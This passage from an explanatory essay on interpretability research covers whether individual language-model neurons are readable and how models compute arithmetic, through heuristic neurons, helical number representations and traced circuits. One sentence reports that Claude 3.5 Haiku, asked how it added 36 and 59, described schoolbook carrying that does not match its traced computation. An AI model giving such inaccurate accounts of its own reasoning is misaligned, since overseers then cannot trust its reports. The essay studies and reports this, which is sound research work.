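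That evidence included the car feature that seemed to spread into several dog neurons. The team thought the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover, but Cammarata reports that no later layer reads that combination. He adds that it was the only such circuit the team showed and the only one he ever saw. If he is right, one misread example helped persuade much of a research field that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

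Reinterpreting that circuit removes one piece of evidence without showing that superposition is rare. To argue that it is rare, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the retrained version. He also studied the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate pole, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative has two poles with one job each. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

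By contrast, earlier studies had found most neurons hard to interpret. Cammarata notes that the median neuron in the one-layer model of *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project from the same year, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

The difference depends partly on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He treats these as offshoots of one function. An annotator who saw only steam engines and voyages might reasonably list two jobs. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and he says it depends on where one draws the line for weak activations. He presents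 the essay as a working hypothesis.

According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's objection is compatible with the 90% figure, because knowing each neuron's main function is far from knowing how billions of weights combine to produce an answer.

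Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report more systematic tests on another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those MLPs, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier parts of the network activated each neuron and how its output affected later parts, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were polysemantic.

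AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, which a second model used to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That test is fairly easy because random text seldom mentions ships, so the test would hardly distinguish a *Titanic* neuron from one for ships in general. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. After the researchers ablated the neuron, these simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

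The figure for weak activations may not apply elsewhere. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody could read 286,000 neurons to explain one token, even if each one were readable. The same group plans to test the 90% estimate but has not yet published the result.

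### Reading what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, approach the problem from the other side. Their study, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, starts with what a neuron contributes to the output. An MLP neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation:

contribution = activation × fixed output vector.

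The researchers translated these vectors into the tokens they promote, and tested the results by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" whether the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who read only the prompts would see two unrelated subjects. An automatic description of what activates this neuron did not mention "John".

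Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This figure counts cases rather than neurons, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. A neuron could still serve one purpose on some prompts and another on others. The figure also depends on treating "John" as one concept, although the hacker's tool and the evangelist share little besides the name.

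These outputs are useful in practice, which is some evidence that the readings are right. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by the same researchers, chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

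### Choosing a neuron as an example

The 2026 studies don't directly contradict the BERT study, because they examined neurons inside MLPs, while Bolukbasi and colleagues examined entries in BERT's final summary of a sentence. A network applies its threshold to each MLP neuron separately, which may lead training to align features with individual neurons. There is less reason to expect this alignment in a summary vector, so it is unsurprising that its entries showed no more patterns than random directions did.

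If the 90% estimate is roughly correct, a readable neuron is a much more representative example than it used to seem. Suppose a paper presents three readable neurons as a random draw. If 1.7% of neurons were readable, the chance of drawing three readable ones would be about one in 200,000, and a reader might suspect that the draw was not random. If 90% were readable, the chance would be 73%. This comparison is only rough, because the two percentages come from different models and different standards.

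Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3%. This partly supports the habit of studying strong activations, but 3% of the Quora dataset would be about 4,900 questions, and the annotators saw only ten. The new studies suggest that a fair example of a neuron would draw texts from across that range and from several datasets, treat the positive and negative extremes separately, and report what the neuron adds as well as what activates it. If the texts fall into distinct groups, the researcher can describe each one, as *NeuronScope* (2026) does automatically for neurons with several patterns.

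A well-described neuron may still be a poor guide to the model's behaviour. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons were still interpretable, since most represented concepts related to the fact. A researcher who found one of them could correctly say what it represents, but would be wrong to say that the model's knowledge of the fact is located there.

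Connections between neurons can also be hard to interpret, even when the neurons themselves are readable. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that components communicate through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so two components can have a large weight between them that does nothing useful. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the possible connections between features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Someone who had correctly labelled both ends of such a connection could easily mistake it for part of a circuit.

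## Arithmetic spread over many small rules

A neuron can be easy to interpret and contribute to a behaviour, yet still be a poor example of how the model produces it, because thousands of other neurons contribute in different ways. Arithmetic is a well-documented case. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how language models answer prompts such as "226-68=". They concluded that the models combine many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than following a single algorithm or recalling memorised answers.

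The researchers studied Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Pythia with 6.9 billion and GPT-J with 6 billion, none of which had extra training in arithmetic. The prompts asked a model to add, subtract, multiply or divide two whole numbers of up to 300, and the researchers kept only those it answered correctly. Each number was a single token, so the model had to produce an answer such as "158" in one step rather than digit by digit.

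### Neurons that follow simple rules

In Llama 3 8B, activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position in the prompt, where MLPs in the second half of the network compute the answer. A circuit with all the MLPs and between 6 and 20 heads, depending on the operation, had a high average faithfulness of 0.96. But each MLP has about 14,000 neurons, so the circuit leaves most of the computation unexplained.

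The researchers therefore patched neurons one at a time. For each operation, the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for high faithfulness. That is 3,200 neurons, or about 1.5% of the neurons in those layers. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

To find out what a neuron did, they recorded its activation for every pair of numbers and worked out which answers its output promotes. They identified five kinds of rule:

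| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | Fires for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | Fires for additions in which a number leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5 |
| Digit pattern | Fires for additions whose answer has 6 as its tens digit |
| Equal numbers | Fires for subtractions such as 45 − 45, and promotes 0 |
| Several answers | Promotes a few unrelated answers to divisions, such as 4, 5 and 7 |

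An automatic procedure then compared each neuron with each rule. For a rule that covered 5,000 prompts, for example, it took the neuron's 5,000 highest-scoring prompts and counted a match if the rule covered at least 60% of them. It matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule.

The list of rules was long, with 249 for remainders alone (83 each for the first number, the second number and the answer). Accidental matches are unlikely for narrow rules. If a neuron's response didn't depend on remainders, only about 8% of its top prompts would fit a rule for one remainder after division by 13. But about 50% would fit the rule for even numbers, so a modestly stronger response to even numbers could be enough for a match.

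A label can also be correct but too general. The procedure matched one subtraction neuron to the rule for answers divisible by 8. The ten numbers this neuron promotes most, which include 192, 384 and 96, are all multiples of 16. If it promoted all multiples of 8 equally, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand.

### How weak rules single out one answer

A neuron can follow a rule about the answer to 226 − 68 without having the answer. Both numbers are even, so the answer is even. They leave remainders of 1 and 3 after division by 5, so the answer leaves a remainder of 3. And 230 − 70 is 160, so the answer is probably between 150 and 180. Suppose that three neurons follow these rules, and a fourth promotes answers with 5 as the tens digit:

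| Rule | Numbers from 0 to 999 that fit |
|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 31 |
| Remainder of 3 after division by 5 | 200 |
| Even | 500 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 100 |

Each rule on its own leaves at least 31 candidates. If each neuron adds 2 to the logit of every number that fits its rule, 158 gains 8, because it is the only number that fits all four. Sixteen others, including 156, 168 and 258, fit three rules and gain 6. With no other influence on the logits, 158 would be about seven times as probable as any one of them, and the model would output it.

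Without the tens-digit neuron, 158 would tie with 168 and 178. But if the model also had a neuron for answers between 150 and 160, it would still get the sum right. This kind of redundancy helps explain why the model still answered many prompts correctly after Nikankin and colleagues ablated all the neurons that matched a given rule. On prompts to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. The drop was generally smaller on other prompts.

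They then worked out which rules applied to each prompt and ablated neurons from all of those rules together. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply. In Pythia, removing 25 applicable neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero. This is the best evidence for their account, because they used the numbers in the prompt and the correct answer to predict which neurons would matter.

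The account explains mistakes less well. On average, prompts that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more applicable neurons than prompts it got right. The neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was only slightly lower on the failed prompts.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the same ability quite differently. They studied GPT-J, the same Pythia model and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers below 100, and began with how the residual stream represents each number. They found that they could approximate the representation of a number a as

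a × v + sum over T of [cos(2πa/T) × u(T) + sin(2πa/T) × w(T)],

where T takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100, and v, u(T) and w(T) are directions fitted to the model's activations. The first term places the numbers along a line and the others place them on circles. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use the same name for this version with four circles.

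They propose that the models add by combining angles, as in the clock method for small modular-addition networks. For 36 + 59, the angles would be:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Total, less full turns | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

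Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the last circle. Although that circle seems to make the others unnecessary, using several periods leaves more room for error, as it does in the small networks.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum and patched in the first number's activation from another sum. This raised the logit of that other sum's answer by up to 8.34. Patching in only the helix approximation raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same size and 3.09 for a polynomial. The helix also worked for numbers they had left out of the fit. When they fitted it to the numbers in shuffled order, it had no useful effect.

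The researchers then traced the steps through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the answer, and later MLPs turn it into logits. About 1% of the neurons were enough to get 80% of the sums right. When they replaced the input to each of these neurons with a formula based on the helix, the model kept about three-quarters of that performance.

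The helix also helps to explain GPT-J's mistakes. When the model gave a wrong number, it was exactly 10 too low 46% of the time and exactly 10 too high 28% of the time. A circle with period 10 promotes 85 and 105 as well as a correct answer of 95, so we would expect errors of 10 if the rest of the signal were too weak. Failure to carry does not seem to explain the errors, because answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the sum required carrying.

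Kantamneni and Tegmark could not work out exactly how the MLPs turn two helices into one. The helix for the answer also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that this model uses other methods as well. They tried five other tasks in GPT-J, and the helix did worse than the statistical summary on three of them, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5. The helix may therefore describe the numbers in a sum well without fully describing how the model represents numbers.

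### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and finds two paths working in parallel. One path leads from features for the numbers' approximate sizes to a feature for sums near 92. The other leads from features for their last digits to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which promotes answers ending in 5.

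The rough path does not have to be very accurate. If it narrows the answer to between 87 and 96, knowing that the last digit is 5 is enough to identify 95, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5.

Interventions supported the division into paths. Suppressing the rough-size features for the two inputs weakened the rough path but did not affect the last-digit path. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in contexts very different from ordinary sums. In one list of academic references, it helped Haiku predict a publication year from a journal's volume number. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

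That makes the feature a good example of a part that the model reuses, but it cannot represent addition as a whole, since it would be equally active for 16 + 19 and 36 + 59. When asked how it had reached 95, Haiku described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which does not match the traced paths.

### Whether the accounts are rivals

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier studies of arithmetic into those that find algorithms and those that find heuristics. The two groups do not seem clearly separate, because both include studies that describe numbers with waves.

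Part of the difference comes from what the researchers were looking for. Nikankin and colleagues wanted to know which sums activate a neuron and which answers it promotes, while Kantamneni and Tegmark wanted to know the shape that many neurons jointly read from and write to. A neuron that fires for even answers both follows a remainder rule and responds to a wave with period 2. The traced paths in Haiku fall between these levels, since each combines many features but covers only one aspect of the answer.

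Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connected the neurons to the circles more directly. They found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is six months after August?" by first adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they patched the relevant part of the activations into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14 or, oddly, 114.

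The model used the same small group of neurons in layer 18 for this and for ordinary addition. Ablating 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in that layer's MLP reduced it only to 86%.

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron's output is like an arrow on the circle for that period, and the arrows add up to one that points to the right answer. Two of the neurons track whether the answer is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues ablated only these two, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours. Depending on whether researchers studied one of these neurons or the whole group, they could correctly describe what they found as a rule about even numbers or as the computation of an angle.

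The 28 neurons are few enough to suggest that addition might have a compact mechanism, but they depend on earlier layers to supply the two numbers and on later layers to produce the answer. Feucht and colleagues also suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods, and they caution that the mechanism may not generalise to other models.

Some disagreement remains because the neuron for multiples of 8 and a rule for equal numbers do not fit naturally on a helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that a model may combine the clock method with others. If so, the helix describes an important part of the collection of rules, and the dispute is about how much lies outside it. Their formula for GPT-J's neurons leaves about a quarter of the performance unexplained, which could be due to other rules or to an imperfect fit.

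The studies also used different sums. GPT-J got 23% of additions right on Nikankin and colleagues' prompts, which used numbers up to 300, but 80.5% on the helix study's two-digit sums, where the prompts also included an instruction to answer with a number. GPT-J could use a different mixture of methods on each set.

### Numbers of different lengths

Arithmetic circuits can look more unified than this. The circuits Rai and colleagues found mostly worked across wordings, but their nodes were whole attention heads and MLPs. A circuit that includes a whole MLP includes every rule inside it, so it can transfer to new sums even if those sums rely on different neurons.

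Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, looks for differences that a yes-or-no list of edges could miss. Sun keeps the score of every edge, not just the highest-scoring ones, and calls the full set of scores a "soft circuit". An edge's score is the average effect of ablating it. To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks the edges by score for each subtask and calculates the correlation K between the rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. Two soft circuits are α-equivalent if K is at least α. A model is ε-stable on a task if the average K between randomly chosen subtasks is greater than ε for every way of dividing up the task that the researcher considers.

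Sun applied this to Gemma 2 2B, dividing addition into 64 subtasks by how many digits each number has, from one to eight. At α = 0.4, all the subtasks belonged to one family. At 0.6, they formed about five, including one for numbers of equal length, one for sums with a longer first number, and one for sums with a longer second number.

Since a + b = b + a, a model with a general method for addition should do equally well on both orders. Gemma did better when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. The differences between circuits therefore matched differences in accuracy, but this correlation in one model does not show that one caused the other.

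The number of families depends heavily on α, and no value of α is obviously right. As with edge overlap, a correlation of 0.6 is hard to interpret without a repeated search on the same subtask. Sun also acknowledges that the measure ignores cases where different edges carry out the same procedure. Long numbers add a problem that the single-token sums in the other studies don't have. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a larger Gemma 2 model reads each digit as a separate token, so it must somehow combine them.

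A model can switch circuits and still generalise. Sun also tested the language model phi-1.5 on logical expressions. When an expression contained only "not" and a truth value, brackets should have made no difference, but adding them changed the circuits, and accuracy fell by 40%. When expressions also contained "and", brackets could change the order of evaluation, so a different circuit was reasonable. The circuits changed again, but accuracy stayed about the same.

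### Describing the collection

The neuron for answers between 150 and 180 is a good example of a range rule. As an example of subtraction it would mislead, even if described correctly, because it cannot distinguish 158 from 30 other answers. Choosing a clearer neuron or testing this one more thoroughly would not help. The neuron represents neurons of its kind, and a reader who wants to know how the model subtracts also needs to know what other kinds there are and how much each contributes.

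Nikankin and colleagues come close to providing this with their list of rules. But their 91% is the share of important neurons that match a rule, not the share of the behaviour that the rules explain. The unmatched 9% could contribute much more or much less than 9% of the model's accuracy. Keeping only the matched neurons, and then only the unmatched ones, would give a better idea of how much each group contributes.

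Dividing the behaviour among the types of rule is harder, because the effect of one type depends on which others are present. Suppose a model gets 95% of sums right with both digit rules and range rules, 40% with only digit rules, 10% with only range rules and none with neither. Ablating the digit rules lowers accuracy by 85 points and ablating the range rules lowers it by 55, which adds up to 140 points rather than 95. If the types could replace each other, as backup heads do, the drops would add up to less than 95.

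One solution is to add the types in every possible order and average what each one gains:

| Type | Gain if added first | Gain if added second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit rules | 40 | 85 | 62.5 |
| Range rules | 10 | 55 | 32.5 |

The averages add up to 95. If there are too many types to test every order, researchers can estimate the averages from a random sample of orders. They would need separate figures for numbers of different lengths and for each operation, since many of the neurons differ between operations. They could then present one neuron of each type as an illustration, along with that type's share of the behaviour, and report separately how much of the behaviour no type explains.
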